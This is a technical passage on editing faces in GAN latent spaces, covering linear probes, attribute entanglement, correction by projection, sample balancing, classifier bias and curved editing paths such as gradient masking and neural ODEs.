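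The VQVAE and the normalising flow had the most linearly separable codes. The diffusion model did poorly because its "codes" were photographs so noisy that even a good probe could recover little from them. In the other three models, the probes for Male and Heavy Makeup reached about 80 per cent. Heavy Makeup is the other label that Wu and colleagues discarded as subjective, so a subjective label can still be fairly easy for a linear probe to predict, in this case perhaps because heavy makeup is so closely correlated with gender.

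The test is too small to compare Young with Attractive reliably. Badrinath and colleagues used 200 held-out photographs for each attribute, half with it and half without. At 80 per cent accuracy, the sampling error on each figure is nearly three points, so two attributes would have to differ by about eight points for the difference to be convincing. Even a large gap would be hard to interpret, because the probes were trained on CelebA's labels, and the disagreement rates suggest accuracy ceilings of about 91 per cent for Young and 75 per cent for Attractive. Young could therefore score 16 points higher even if both boundaries were perfectly linear.

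Badrinath and colleagues also ran an experiment more relevant to GANs. They fitted linear maps from one model's codes to another's, including from the W codes of a StyleGAN2-type generator to the codes of the VAE, the VQVAE and the flow. They then checked whether a probe's prediction from the translated code matched its prediction from the second model's own code for the same picture. A linear map followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe, so wherever the predictions match, a hyperplane in W reproduces them. The predictions matched relatively often, and generally matched best for attributes connected with gender. This modestly supports the idea that W has usable directions for many labels, especially those that overlap with gender, as Attractive probably does.

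A probe for Attractive will probably separate CelebA's yes-or-no labels poorly because the people who supply such labels disagree so much. A linear model fits the averaged ratings of StyleGAN2 faces reasonably well. The underlying boundary in W might be curved, but nobody has yet shown that a curved model would predict those ratings better.

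## Entanglement: why changing one attribute changes others

Making a StyleGAN face look older often also adds glasses. This is an example of entanglement, where an edit meant for one attribute also changes another. Entanglement is a property of the edit rather than of the pair of attributes, since one way of ageing a face may add glasses while another doesn't.

Correlation between attributes and overlap between their probe directions are easy to confuse with entanglement. Age and eyeglasses may be correlated in the data, because older people wear glasses more often, and their probe directions may point partly the same way. Neither fact implies that ageing a face will add glasses. Suppose each code has two numbers, an age score w₁ and a glasses score w₂, with a correlation of 0.4 across the generator's codes. Older faces then have glasses more often, but the two directions are at right angles,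 so adding (1, 0) to a code changes only its age.

### Correlation, angle and re-scoring

Shen and colleagues measured all three. They ran their classifiers on the training photographs and on 500,000 generated faces, and computed the correlation between each pair of attribute scores. They also computed the cosine of the angle between each pair of probe directions, which is n₁ · n₂ for vectors of length 1. The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. They measured entanglement by editing 2,000 generated faces, running the classifiers on the results and averaging the change in each score, a procedure called re-scoring.

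In PGGAN, the cosines between probe directions followed the same pattern as the correlations between attributes. Age, gender and eyeglasses were strongly correlated with one another in the photographs and almost as strongly in the generated faces. Pose and smile were nearly independent of everything else.

In Z, the cosines between attribute directions should match the correlations between attribute scores. If both scores are linear in z, they are s₁ = λ₁(n₁ · z) and s₂ = λ₂(n₂ · z), where n₁ and n₂ are unit vectors. The 512 numbers in z are independent and have variance 1, so the scores have covariance λ₁λ₂(n₁ · n₂) and standard deviations λ₁ and λ₂. Their correlation is therefore exactly n₁ · n₂, which is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. This need not hold in W, where the codes vary much more in some directions than in others.

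The table gives the re-scoring results for the three correlated attributes. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher gender score means more masculine.

| Space | Edit | Change in age | Change in gender | Change in eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, Z | Older | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| PGGAN, Z | More masculine | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
| PGGAN, Z | Add glasses | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Older | 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
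| StyleGAN, Z | More masculine | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Add glasses | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| StyleGAN, W | Older | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| StyleGAN, W | More masculine | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| StyleGAN, W | Add glasses | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.41 |

Ageing a PGGAN face raises its gender score by 0.35, which is 70 per cent of the rise in its age score. Ageing a face in StyleGAN's W space raises its gender score by only 0.03, but still raises its glasses score by 0.20.

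The effects aren't symmetrical. In PGGAN, adding glasses raises the age score by 0.19, but ageing raises the glasses score by only 0.08. Shen and colleagues counted this asymmetry as extra information, because a cosine is the same in both directions. Part of the asymmetry comes from scale. Even the glasses direction raises the glasses score by only 0.24, so the effect of any other direction on that score will look small. If all the edits were equally long, we can correct for this by dividing the change in each attribute's score by the change that its own direction produces. The result is 0.08 / 0.24 = 0.33 for the effect of ageing on glasses and 0.19 / 0.50 = 0.38 for the reverse, which is nearly symmetrical. In W, the same calculation gives 0.49 and 0.17, a difference that a single angle between two straight directions cannot explain.

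### Subtracting one direction from another

Shen and colleagues proposed a simple correction for entangled directions, which they called conditional manipulation. To change attribute 1 without changing attribute 2, they replaced n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

This subtracts the part of n₁ that lies along n₂. Suppose codes have three numbers, the age direction is n₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the glasses direction is n₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so moving a code 2 units along n₁ raises the probe's age score by 2 and its glasses score by 0.96. The corrected direction is

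(0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.48 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.512, −0.384)

The dot product of the projected age direction with n₂ is 0.307 − 0.307 = 0, so moving along it leaves the glasses score unchanged. Its length is only 0.88, so age changes more slowly, and the code has to move 2.28 units instead of 2 to raise the age score by 2. The extra distance is small here, but with a cosine of 0.9 the code would have to move 2.3 times as far as along the original direction, and long moves degrade the image.

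Protecting several attributes at once requires subtracting from n₁ its projection onto the space spanned by their directions. Subtracting the projection onto each direction in turn works only if the directions are at right angles to each other. Otherwise, the second subtraction puts back some of what the first removed.

The correction works fairly well in Z. In PGGAN's pictures, people turn male as they age along the original direction but keep their gender along the corrected one. Doubinsky, Audebert and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-attribute balanced sampling for disentangled GAN controls*, repeated the experiment with their own classifiers and probes. Along PGGAN's original glasses direction, the glasses score rose by 0.39 and the gender score by 0.34. After they made the direction perpendicular to those for age, gender and smile, the scores rose by 0.27 and 0.10. The change in gender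 fell from 87 per cent of the change in glasses to 37 per cent, so a good deal of entanglement remained. The subtraction only guarantees that the probe's gender score stays the same, so the gender of the generated face can still change.

### Right angles in W, and glasses all the same

In W, Shen and colleagues found that almost all the probe directions were already at right angles. The subtraction barely changes them, so it can't remove any entanglement, and ageing still adds glasses. This is puzzling if scores have an even scale, because moving along the age direction raises the glasses score 0.49 times as much as moving along the glasses direction does. The two directions should then have a cosine of about 0.49, which is an angle of about 61 degrees.

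Right angles between attribute directions in W are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in 512 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so nearly any two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular. Perpendicular directions can also produce overlapping changes in the picture. Suppose a generator turns a code (w₁, w₂) into a picture of two pixels, with brightness w₁ and w₁ + w₂. Adding (1, 0) to the code brightens both pixels, while adding (0, 1) brightens only the second. These perpendicular steps change the pixels by (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are only 45 degrees apart.

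*MD-Face* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains an editing network on this second angle. It multiplies each direction by the generator's Jacobian and compares the resulting changes in the image, because matching directions in the latent space doesn't guarantee clean edits when the generator is nonlinear. However, attributes can overlap in the image without being entangled. Glasses and wrinkles around the eyes change many of the same pixels, even when an edit adds one without the other.

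Shen and colleagues suggested that W "over-disentangles" attributes and stores some combinations, such as a man with eyeglasses, as separate styles. Their evidence is that the cosines in W no longer match the correlations in the photographs. But the two-number example with a correlation of 0.4 has the same mismatch without any such style, because the codes are correlated. The suggestion also doesn't explain why moving at right angles to the glasses direction should add glasses. In their discussion, they blamed the assumption of linearity for the failure of long edits and recommended nonlinear edits.

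*Heredity-aware Child Face Image Generation with Latent Space Disentanglement* (2021) did separate age from glasses in W by subtraction. It learned its directions from 10,000 StyleGAN faces and found a cosine of 0.13 between age and eyeglasses, about three times what would be expected from random vectors. Ageing along the original direction added glasses, and ageing along the corrected direction did not, although the two directions were only about 7 degrees apart. With an even scale and Shen and colleagues' figures, a cosine of 0.13 would raise the glasses score by about 0.13 × 0.41 = 0.05, a quarter of the 0.20 they measured. This study's probes may have been more accurate than Shen and colleagues', or the small correction may have been enough to keep some borderline faces from getting glasses. Either way, a nearly perpendicular pair of directions may still be worth correcting.

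Entanglement could also depend on where the codes lie in W. *SC2GAN* (2023) found that age and eyeglasses are correlated both in FFHQ and in StyleGAN's output, and that the part of W with the most old faces consists mostly of old people with glasses. Moving the code of a young face without glasses towards "old" therefore tends to bring it into a region where most faces have glasses. This explanation is plausible, but StyleGAN can also generate old people without glasses. Doubinsky and colleagues found all 16 combinations of age, gender, smile and glasses among 500,000 random StyleGAN faces.

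### How a curved bystander spoils a straight edit

Curvature could cause entanglement even if both probe directions were exactly right. Let g(w) be the bystander's score, and move the code a distance a along a direction n of length 1. For short distances,

g(w + a n) − g(w) ≈ a (n · ∇g) + (a²/2)(n · Hn)

The gradient ∇g lists the rate at which g changes with each number in the code. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how those rates change as the code changes. If g is linear, H is zero and only the first term remains, so choosing n perpendicular to ∇g removes the entanglement completely. If g is nonlinear, the same choice removes the first term but leaves the second, which grows with the square of the distance moved.

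Suppose the age score is w₁ and the bystander's score is g(w) = w₂ + 0.1w₁². We start from a code with w₁ = 0 and move it a distance a along the age direction n = (1, 0). The gradient of g at the starting code is (0, 1), so n · ∇g = 0. The only nonzero entry in H is 0.2, so the bystander's score rises by (a²/2) × 0.2 = 0.1a², which is 0.1 at a distance of 1 and 0.9 at a distance of 3. Someone who checked the edit only at a distance of 1 might reasonably conclude that it leaves the bystander alone.

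A linear probe would not detect this entanglement. If the codes are symmetrical about w₁ = 0, then w₁² is uncorrelated with w₁, and a linear fit to the bystander's score gives the direction (0, 1). The scores are uncorrelated and the directions are at right angles, so the subtraction changes nothing and long edits remain entangled.

Other starting faces respond differently. If the starting code has w₁ = 1, the score changes by 0.2a + 0.1a², which is 0.3 at a distance of 1 and 1.5 at a distance of 3. If it has w₁ = −1, the score changes by −0.2a + 0.1a², so it first falls by 0.1 and then rises, reaching 0.3 above its starting value at a distance of 3. No fixed correction to the direction works for all three faces.

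The effect of an edit similarly depends on the starting face in *GANSpace* (2020), which finds directions by principal component analysis of the codes rather than from labels. Moving along its "Wrinkles" direction makes adults look older but has no significant effect on a child's face. The training photographs probably included few wrinkled children, and *GANSpace* attributes several such restrictions to the training set.

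### When the edited attribute is the curved one

Entanglement can also come from following a curved attribute too closely. Suppose the age score is f(w) = w₁ + 0.5w₂² and the gender score is w₂. Some editing methods recompute the direction at every step so that it always points along the steepest rise in the target score. For this score the steepest direction is the gradient, (1, w₂), so the code moves according to

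dw₁/dt = 1 and dw₂/dt = w₂

The second equation has the solution w₂(t) = w₂(0) × eᵗ. A face that starts with a gender score of 0.5 reaches 0.5 × 2.718 ≈ 1.36 after one unit of time. Adding the fixed vector (1, 0) instead raises the age score by 1 and does not change the gender score.

The curved path raises the age score by 1.80 over a distance of about 1.33, while the straight edit needs a distance of 1.80 to do the same. The curved path is shorter because it also changes gender, which affects the age score. The steepest path changes every feature that raises the target score, whether or not the editor wanted it to change. A position-dependent direction therefore needs a separate penalty for changing other attributes, just as a fixed direction may need a correction.

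A signed average can hide this kind of entanglement. A face with a gender score of −0.5 moves to −1.36, so masculine faces become more masculine and feminine faces more feminine. If the starting faces are evenly balanced, the average change in gender is zero even though almost every face has changed. Re-scoring results should therefore include the average absolute change as well as the signed average that Shen and colleagues used.

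### Three possible causes and how to test them

The same change in the score of an attribute that the edit didn't target could come from correlated samples, a biased classifier or curvature. The example in the table is glasses appearing during an age edit.

| Cause | What one would expect | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's training codes contain mostly old people with glasses and young people without | The glasses score starts rising with the first small step, roughly in proportion to distance | Refit the age probe on codes for which age and glasses are unrelated |
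| The glasses classifier gives old faces higher scores | The score rises but no glasses appear in the picture | Ask people to check the edited pictures |
| The glasses score is curved | The effect grows faster than the distance and depends on the starting face | Edit each face by a, 2a, −a and −2a and compare the changes |

The last test can separate the two terms of the formula. Reversing the edit changes the sign of the proportional term but not the squared term, so half the sum of the changes at a and −a is the squared term, and half their difference is the proportional term. In the example that started from w₁ = 1, the changes at 1 and −1 are 0.3 and −0.1, so the squared term is 0.1 and the proportional term is 0.2, which matches the formula. The test should use the classifier's raw output rather than a probability, because probabilities level off near 0 and 1.

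### Balancing the sample

Doubinsky and colleagues tested the first cause. Most random PGGAN faces with glasses are old men, while most without glasses are young women. A vector that separates the two groups therefore tends to point partly towards "old" and "male".

To avoid this, they sorted generated faces into the 16 combinations of age, gender, smile and glasses, after discarding any that their classifier was less than 90 per cent sure of. They then picked combinations at random and drew a face from each pick until they had the latent codes of 1,000 faces, about 62 from each combination. They calculated an attribute's direction by subtracting the average code of the faces without it from the average code of the faces with it. For comparison, they also fitted support vector machines to random codes in the usual way.

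The age direction makes faces younger. The table shows how this edit changes each attribute's score, so a negative number for glasses means the edit removes them.

| Space | Method | Young | Eyeglasses | Masculine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGGAN, Z | Random codes | 0.15 | −0.04 | −0.31 |
| PGGAN, Z | Random codes, then subtraction | 0.13 | −0.02 | −0.11 |
| PGGAN, Z | Balanced codes | 0.14 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
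| StyleGAN, Z | Random codes | 0.18 | −0.12 | −0.25 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Random codes, then subtraction | 0.15 | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| StyleGAN, Z | Balanced codes | 0.17 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| StyleGAN, W | Random codes | 0.20 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| StyleGAN, W | Balanced codes | 0.20 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

In Z, balancing removes about half of the entanglement, roughly as much as subtraction does, so correlated samples are an important cause there. In W, balancing makes little difference to glasses and slightly increases the effect on gender. Balancing did help noticeably in the W of a smaller StyleGAN that makes 256 × 256 pixel images, so the result depends on the model.

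The comparison changes the method as well as the balance of the codes, since the balanced directions come from averages and the others from support vector machines. The change of method probably doesn't explain the gains in Z. With unbalanced codes, the difference between the averages would include the full imbalance in gender and age, so switching to averages alone should make the results worse. The comparison may still understate how well the ordinary method can do, because a thousand codes is about Cover's limit for W and Z, so these support vector machines must have picked up a lot of noise.

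Shen and colleagues found that ageing a face in W changed the gender score by 0.03 for a change of 0.54 in age. Doubinsky and colleagues used the same kind of probe and the same generator design, also trained on FFHQ, but found a change of 0.11 in gender for only 0.20 in age. Relative to the change in age, that is about ten times as much entanglement, so a single re-scoring figure does not reliably describe W. The noise and the different classifiers may explain the disagreement.

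Balancing also leaves some correlation because it uses yes-or-no labels. Old people with glasses may be older on average than old people without, and age and glasses would then still be correlated within the "old" group. Dividing age into narrower bands would reduce this problem but would also increase the number of combinations, which is already 1,024 for ten yes-or-no attributes.

Some combinations of attributes are rare to begin with. In *GANalyzer*, Fard, Mahoor and colleagues (2023) generated about 100,000 faces with StyleGAN3, a later version of the generator. A classifier rated more than 77 per cent of them happy and about 3 per cent angry, and fewer than 1 per cent were angry women. When Doubinsky and colleagues increased their sample to 10,000 codes, they ran out of rare combinations and entanglement rose again. Reusing rare codes reduced the problem.

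Another approach, which works without discarding anything, is to give the model the labels for the other attributes while it fits the direction. *Controlled Face Manipulation and Synthesis for Data Augmentation* (2026) does this for individual facial movements that tend to occur together, such as the parts of a smile. Because the other movements enter the fit separately, the direction for one movement doesn't have to account for the rest. The method then subtracts the directions of other unwanted attributes.

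### Biased classifiers

An attribute classifier can itself confuse one attribute with another. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier usually recognised lipstick on women but might miss it on men, and that their grey-hair classifier recognised grey hair on men but might miss it on women. A higher raw output from the lipstick classifier means less lipstick. In their examples, a face with strong lipstick scored 4.24, on the "no lipstick" side, while another face scored only 0.79 even after its lipstick was edited to the weakest setting.

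This bias can enter through both the training labels and the evaluation. If the classifier labels the training codes, a probe for lipstick will partly capture gender, and the resulting edit will change the face. If the classifier re-scores the edited images, a clean gender edit may seem to add lipstick although the lips look the same. Using one classifier for both makes the bias hard to detect, because the probe and the measurement share it. A second classifier trained on different photographs would help, but human checks would be better, since most face classifiers are trained on photographs of the same celebrities.

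Classifier bias probably doesn't explain why glasses appear when StyleGAN faces age, because people rarely disagree about whether a face is wearing glasses, and the glasses are visible in Shen and colleagues' pictures. It more plausibly explains why adding glasses raised the age score, by 0.09 in W and 0.37 in Z. A classifier that had learned to associate glasses with age from its training photographs might give a higher score even if the rest of the face stayed the same. Bias may also affect the smile results, since adding a smile in W lowered the age score by 0.15, but ageing a face lowered its smile score by only 0.02.

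### Attribute Dependency

Wu and colleagues designed Attribute Dependency, a measure of entanglement, with some of these problems in mind. It uses the change in the classifier's raw output rather than the yes-or-no answer. For a single face, they found that this change follows the visible strength of lipstick fairly well even when the answer is wrong. The raw output also keeps changing when the probability is already close to 1, as it is for a woman with either light or heavy lipstick.

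Let lᵢ be the raw output for attribute i, Δlᵢ its change after an edit, and σ(lᵢ) its standard deviation over 500,000 generated images. If k attributes other than the target have classifiers, then

mean-AD = the average over edited images of (1/k) Σ Δlᵢ / σ(lᵢ)

where the sum runs over those k attributes. A second version, max-AD, takes the largest of the k changes for each image instead of their mean, so a single badly affected attribute can't disappear among 29 unaffected ones. As printed, the formula has no absolute-value signs. Rises and falls would then cancel, so it presumably refers to the size of each change.

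Wu and colleagues compared methods by making each one change the target by the same amount. This is fairer than using a fixed step, because a method can't get a good result by barely editing the face. They chose faces with little of the target attribute, but not those with the least, and edited each one until its target output had changed by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 standard deviation. They found the required strength by repeatedly halving the range of possible strengths, and dropped the faces for which this failed. They used the same 3,000 faces for every method.

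They also ran a control with no edit, keeping each face's code and changing only the generator's noise inputs, which affect fine details. The classifiers' outputs still changed slightly, and only changes larger than this count as evidence of entanglement.

Measuring the change in a classifier's output doesn't remove the classifier's bias. If the lipstick output depends partly on gender, a gender edit will change it even if the lips stay the same. The measure also penalises any change in other attributes, even grey hair added by an age edit.

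For gender, grey hair and lipstick, Wu and colleagues found less Attribute Dependency with their single style channels than with ordinary probe directions. The probe direction for grey hair added wrinkles, for example. Each channel is a straight direction in S, so these edits did not need to follow a curved path to change other attributes less.

### Is curvature to blame for the glasses?

Nobody has published the test with edits of a, 2a, −a and −2a for age and glasses in W, but existing results allow a rough answer. The squared term has the same sign in both directions, so if it were the main cause, making faces younger would add glasses just as making them older does. Shen and colleagues found that making faces older in W raised the glasses score by 0.20 (0.37 per unit of change in the age score), while Doubinsky and colleagues found that making them younger lowered it by 0.11 (0.55 per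 unit). The studies used different probes and classifiers, so the sizes aren't comparable, but the opposite signs suggest that most of the effect comes from the proportional term.

The age direction is therefore probably not perpendicular to the direction in which the glasses score rises, even though it is nearly perpendicular to the glasses probe. This could happen if the glasses probe is inaccurate. By Stein's lemma, a linear fit to a score in Z gives the score's average gradient over all codes, even when the score is curved, because the codes follow a standard normal distribution. Subtracting the probe direction in Z should then remove the proportional term on average. The codes in W don't follow a normal distribution, so the direction of a linear fit there can differ from the average gradient.

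One could check this without a probe for glasses. Because the generator and the classifier are both neural networks, one can calculate the gradient of the glasses score at several thousand codes, average the gradients and subtract that average direction from the age direction. If short age edits then stopped adding glasses, the inaccurate probe was the cause. If glasses came back only on longer edits, that would suggest curvature.

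Editing only some of StyleGAN's layers can also reduce entanglement. When Shen and colleagues applied directions to a few layers at a time, the glasses direction had almost all of its effect in the first four layers and practically none in the rest. The age direction still raised the age score by 0.23 when they applied it only to the fifth and sixth layers, and by 0.19 when they applied it only to the seventh and eighth. Ageing a face through layers five to eight should therefore rarely add glasses, but it would also leave out whatever the earlier layers contribute to the shape of an older face.

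## Editing along curved paths, compared with straight ones

An edit can start in a different direction for each latent code, and it can change direction as the code moves, rather than adding the same vector to every face. Methods that do one or both usually change fewer attributes besides the target than moving along a probe direction does. But few published comparisons isolate the effect of the path's shape, because the curved methods usually also had a different training goal.

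Suppose again that a generator stores hue on a circle, as w = (cos θ, sin θ). At any code w, the direction that moves the hue forward is f(w) = (−w₂, w₁). The table shows three ways of using f to move the code (1, 0) forward by one radian, or 57.3 degrees.

| How the edit uses f | Final code | Final angle (degrees) | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of length 1 | (1, 1) | 45.0 | 1.41 |
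| Ten steps, each 0.1 × f, recomputing f each time | (0.57, 0.88) | 57.1 | 1.05 |
| Continuous movement along f | (0.54, 0.84) | 57.3 | 1 |

The direction of the single step depends on the starting code, but the step is still straight, and it ends well outside the circle, where the generator has never trained. Recomputing the direction keeps the code close to the circle.

### A different straight line for each face

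*A Latent Transformer for Disentangled Face Editing in Images and Videos* uses the single-step form,

edited code = w + a f(w)

where a is the strength of the edit and f is one linear layer, f(w) = Aw + c, with a learned matrix A and vector c. Each face gets its own direction, but raising the strength only moves the code further along the same straight line. Edits of this kind don't add up exactly. Two edits of strength a end at a distance of a²|A f(w)| from where one edit of strength 2a ends.

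Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, argued that if f were trained for edits that add up, it would become the same for every code. Zooming in by a factor of two twice, for example, should equal zooming in by four once. If the codes obey the same rule, then f(w) = f(w + a f(w)) for every a. But this only makes f constant along the line on which an edit moves a code. With three numbers per code, f(w) = (cos w₃, sin w₃, 0) meets the condition because the edit never changes w₃, yet codes with different w₃ can move in different directions. The latent transformer's training does not require edits to add up. It uses one strength per code, which depends on how likely the face is to have the attribute already.

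The training loss has three parts. The first rewards switching the target attribute, and the second penalises changes in the other 39. Both use the scores of a frozen nonlinear probe. The penalty is weaker for attributes that correlate with the target, so "chubby" and "double chin" may change together. The third part penalises large moves.

In a test on 1,000 FFHQ photographs, the latent transformer edited beard, gender and smile about as well as InterFaceGAN and GANSpace. When editing other attributes, it preserved more of the non-target attributes at the same rate of success on the target. But when the researchers retrained it without the penalty for changing non-target attributes, changing gender added a beard and changing age altered the mouth. The retrained version could still vary the direction from face to face, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the penalty.

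### Following a classifier's gradient

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Gradient-based Multi-directional Controls in GANs*, trained a small nonlinear probe for each attribute and moved codes in the direction in which its score rises fastest. For a linear probe, that direction is n everywhere. A nonlinear probe's gradient changes from code to code, so they recomputed it at every step:

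1. Calculate the gradient of the target attribute's score at the current code.
2. For each attribute to protect, calculate its gradient at the same code and find the entries with the largest absolute values. Chen and colleagues tried the top 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250.
3. Set those entries of the target's gradient to zero.
4. Move the code by 0.6 times what remains, and repeat.

Steps 2 and 3 limit the side effects of following the steepest path. Suppose codes have four numbers, the age gradient is (0.5, 0.2, −0.6, 0.1) and the glasses gradient is (0.05, 0.7, −0.1, 0.4). For a short move along the age gradient, the glasses score rises by 0.265 for every 0.66 that the age score rises. Glasses depend most on the second and fourth numbers, so masking those two in the age gradient leaves (0.5, 0, −0.6, 0). The glasses score now rises by 0.085 for every 0.61 that the age score rises. Masking removes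 about two thirds of the side effect and only slightly weakens the age edit. Subtracting the projection would remove all of the side effect, at least as measured by the probe.

Chen and colleagues trained each probe on only 30 faces per attribute value. A hyperplane can separate 60 codes in 512 dimensions whatever their labels, so a good fit to the training faces doesn't show that the probe has learned the attribute. How the probe's gradient turns may also depend heavily on the network's random initial weights, so the evidence for the method has to come from the edits.

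The main test used 3,000 StyleGAN2 faces sampled near the classifiers' decision boundaries. For each face, one of four attributes was picked at random, and the latent code was edited until that attribute's label changed. An edit succeeded only if the other three labels stayed the same.

| Method | Gender (%) | Smile (%) | Eyeglasses (%) | Age (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked gradient | 69.4 | 92.5 | 66.3 | 61.4 |
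| InterFaceGAN's probe direction | 58.6 | 90.3 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| GANSpace's direction | 27.7 | 61.5 | none available | 0.6 |
| Single style channels | 8.1 | 73.9 | 35.1 | 0.3 |

Each figure is based on about 750 faces, so a difference between two methods has a sampling error of up to 2.6 points. The masked gradient's lead is clear for gender and fairly convincing for glasses. For age it is only about twice the sampling error, and for smile it could be due to chance. The style channels' failure on age is unsurprising because Wu and colleagues had found no single channel for "young".

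Chen and colleagues kept these edits short, stopping as soon as the label changed, because going further has odd effects. For example, "removing" glasses from someone who isn't wearing any tends to make the person look younger. In a second test, they measured side effects with a version of Attribute Dependency while the target score changed by larger amounts. Ageing a face along the probe direction increasingly affected gender and glasses, whereas the masked gradient kept age separate from both. The masked gradient also did better on gender, but it was only about level with the style channels on smile and worse than them on glasses.

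If a fixed direction is slightly off, its side effects grow in proportion to the distance moved, so entanglement that increases with distance is not by itself a sign of curvature.

Masking also accounts for much of the result. Without it, the gradient path for gender also changed smile, glasses and age, even though the path could curve just as much. Masking the entries for these attributes, one attribute at a time, removed the side effects. A fixed vector can be masked too, and Luevano and colleagues improved their straight age direction this way.

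The gradient method has a clearer advantage for attributes with several values. With fixed directions, changing any of six car colours into any other takes 15 vectors, one for each pair. Chen and colleagues instead trained one classifier on all the colours and followed its gradient for the colour they wanted, whatever the car's current colour. They used a similar method to rotate cars in 45-degree steps, though some results did not preserve the car's three-dimensional shape.

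### Following a differential equation

Khrulkov and colleagues trained the path itself. A code moves according to

dw/dt = f(w) / |f(w)|

where f is a small neural network. A numerical solver follows the equation from the starting code, a technique called a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). Dividing by the length of f gives the code a constant speed of 1, so the time t is also the length of the path. In the simplest version f(w) = Aw + c, the same form as in the latent transformer, but the code's direction is updated continuously instead of staying fixed after the start. If A is zero, the path is straight and its direction is the same for every code.

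To train f for one attribute, they drew a random code, chose the opposite value of the attribute as the target, and moved the code a random distance of up to about 8 to 12 units. They generated the picture, ran an attribute classifier on it, and adjusted f to reduce

loss = −ln p(target value) − (1/N) Σ ln p(original value of attribute j)

The sum covers the N attributes other than the target. If the classifier gives the wanted value a probability of 0.9, that term contributes 0.11 before any division by N, compared with 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. Training therefore favors paths that change one attribute and leave the rest alone. Training took about half an hour per attribute on one graphics processor.

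Khrulkov and colleagues first tested this on two sets of rendered images. Isaac3D has 737,280 images that vary in nine known factors, such as camera height, and MPI3D has 1,036,800 images of a robot arm that vary in seven. The factors fully determine each image, and the classifiers identified them with more than 99 per cent accuracy. These tests therefore avoid the ambiguity that affects labels for age and attractiveness.

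They used two measures. The first, control, is the share of codes that have reached the target value after a given distance. The second is how much the remaining attributes vary along the way, calculated as an entropy divided by its largest possible value, and lower is better. If an attribute with four possible values keeps its original value for nine steps out of ten and takes another for one, its entropy is 0.325 nats, and it scores 0.325 / ln 4 = 0.23. An attribute that changes after the first step and never changes back also scores 0.23, although that is a much worse side effect.

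The curved paths controlled every attribute well, with reasonable side effects. The straight ones either failed on some of the codes or changed more of the other attributes. This was true of InterFaceGAN's directions, with and without subtraction, and of a fixed vector that Khrulkov and colleagues trained with the same loss as the curved paths. The last comparison is strong evidence that no fixed vector works well for some of these attributes, since the trained vector and the curved paths differed only in whether the direction could vary.

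The generators for the rendered images had only three mapping layers instead of StyleGAN's usual eight. Karras and colleagues found that face attributes were less separable with shallower mapping networks, so some of the curvature may be specific to these generators.

Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *StyleFlow*, also solved a differential equation, but they used it to separate a face's attributes from everything else about it. They trained an invertible network Φ that takes a random vector u and a list of 17 attribute values and outputs a StyleGAN code w. To edit a face with code w and attributes s, they run the network backwards to find u, change the list to s', and run it forwards again:

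u = Φ⁻¹(w, s) and w' = Φ(u, s')

The vector u should contain what the attributes leave out, including the person's identity. Gradually changing the attributes moves w along a path that may be curved and depends on the face. Abdal and colleagues reported separating attributes better than linear methods do, but also considered a linear latent space "a useful simplification that produces good results".

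### Learned coordinates and the order of edits

Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, looked for curved paths without using labels. Each path climbs the gradient of a function made of smooth bumps and dips,

f(z) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γᵢ |z − sᵢ|²)

where sᵢ is the centre of a bump, αᵢ its height and γᵢ controls its width. Pairs of very wide bumps with opposite signs give almost straight paths, so training is free to choose those. A second network receives the pictures from before and after a move and must identify which path the code took and how far it went. Training the two together favours paths with clearly different visible effects. The researchers then used classifiers to find which path best matched each attribute.

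They compared this with an earlier method by Voynov and Babenko, which trains straight paths for the same task. In the older PGGAN, the second network identified 99.3 per cent of the curved paths and 90.0 per cent of the straight ones. Over equal distances in a face generator's latent space, the curved path for turning the head covered 44 degrees and the straight one 19. The curved path for smiling changed the smile score by 0.37 and the skin colour score by 0.06, while the straight one changed them by 0.28 and 0.16. The curved paths also correlated somewhat better with four of the five attributes tested. The comparisons are useful because both methods were trained on the same task, though a path chosen without labels may not be the best one for any particular attribute.

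A practical drawback of position-dependent edits is that their order can matter, whereas adding two fixed vectors gives the same code in either order. Suppose one edit adds (1, 0) and another adds (0, w₁), where w₁ is the first coordinate of the current code. Starting from (1, 0), applying the first edit and then the second moves the code to (2, 0) and then (2, 2). Applying them in the opposite order moves it to (1, 1) and then (2, 1). Adding a smile and then ageing the face could therefore produce a different picture from ageing it first, and removing both edits in the wrong order might not restore the original.

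Aoshima and Matsubara, in *Deep Curvilinear Editing*, avoided this by learning a new set of coordinates. They trained an invertible network g that maps the latent space to another space of the same size, where every edit is a move along one axis:

z' = g⁻¹(g(z) + t eₖ)

Here eₖ is the unit vector for axis k and t is the amount of the edit. Edits along different axes can be applied in any order because they are vector additions. Mapping back to the original latent space can bend the paths, but the combined edits still end at the same point whatever their order.

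One example is the remapping u₁ = w₁ − w₂² and u₂ = w₂. Raising u₂ by 1 moves the code w = (0, 0) to (1, 1), and a second increase of 1 moves it to (4, 2), so the step in w depends on where the code is. Raising u₁ by 1 adds (1, 0) to any code. From (0, 0), one edit of each kind gives (2, 1) in either order. Shukor and colleagues trained their invertible remapping on attribute labels, while Aoshima and Matsubara trained theirs on Voynov and Babenko's task, which uses no labels.

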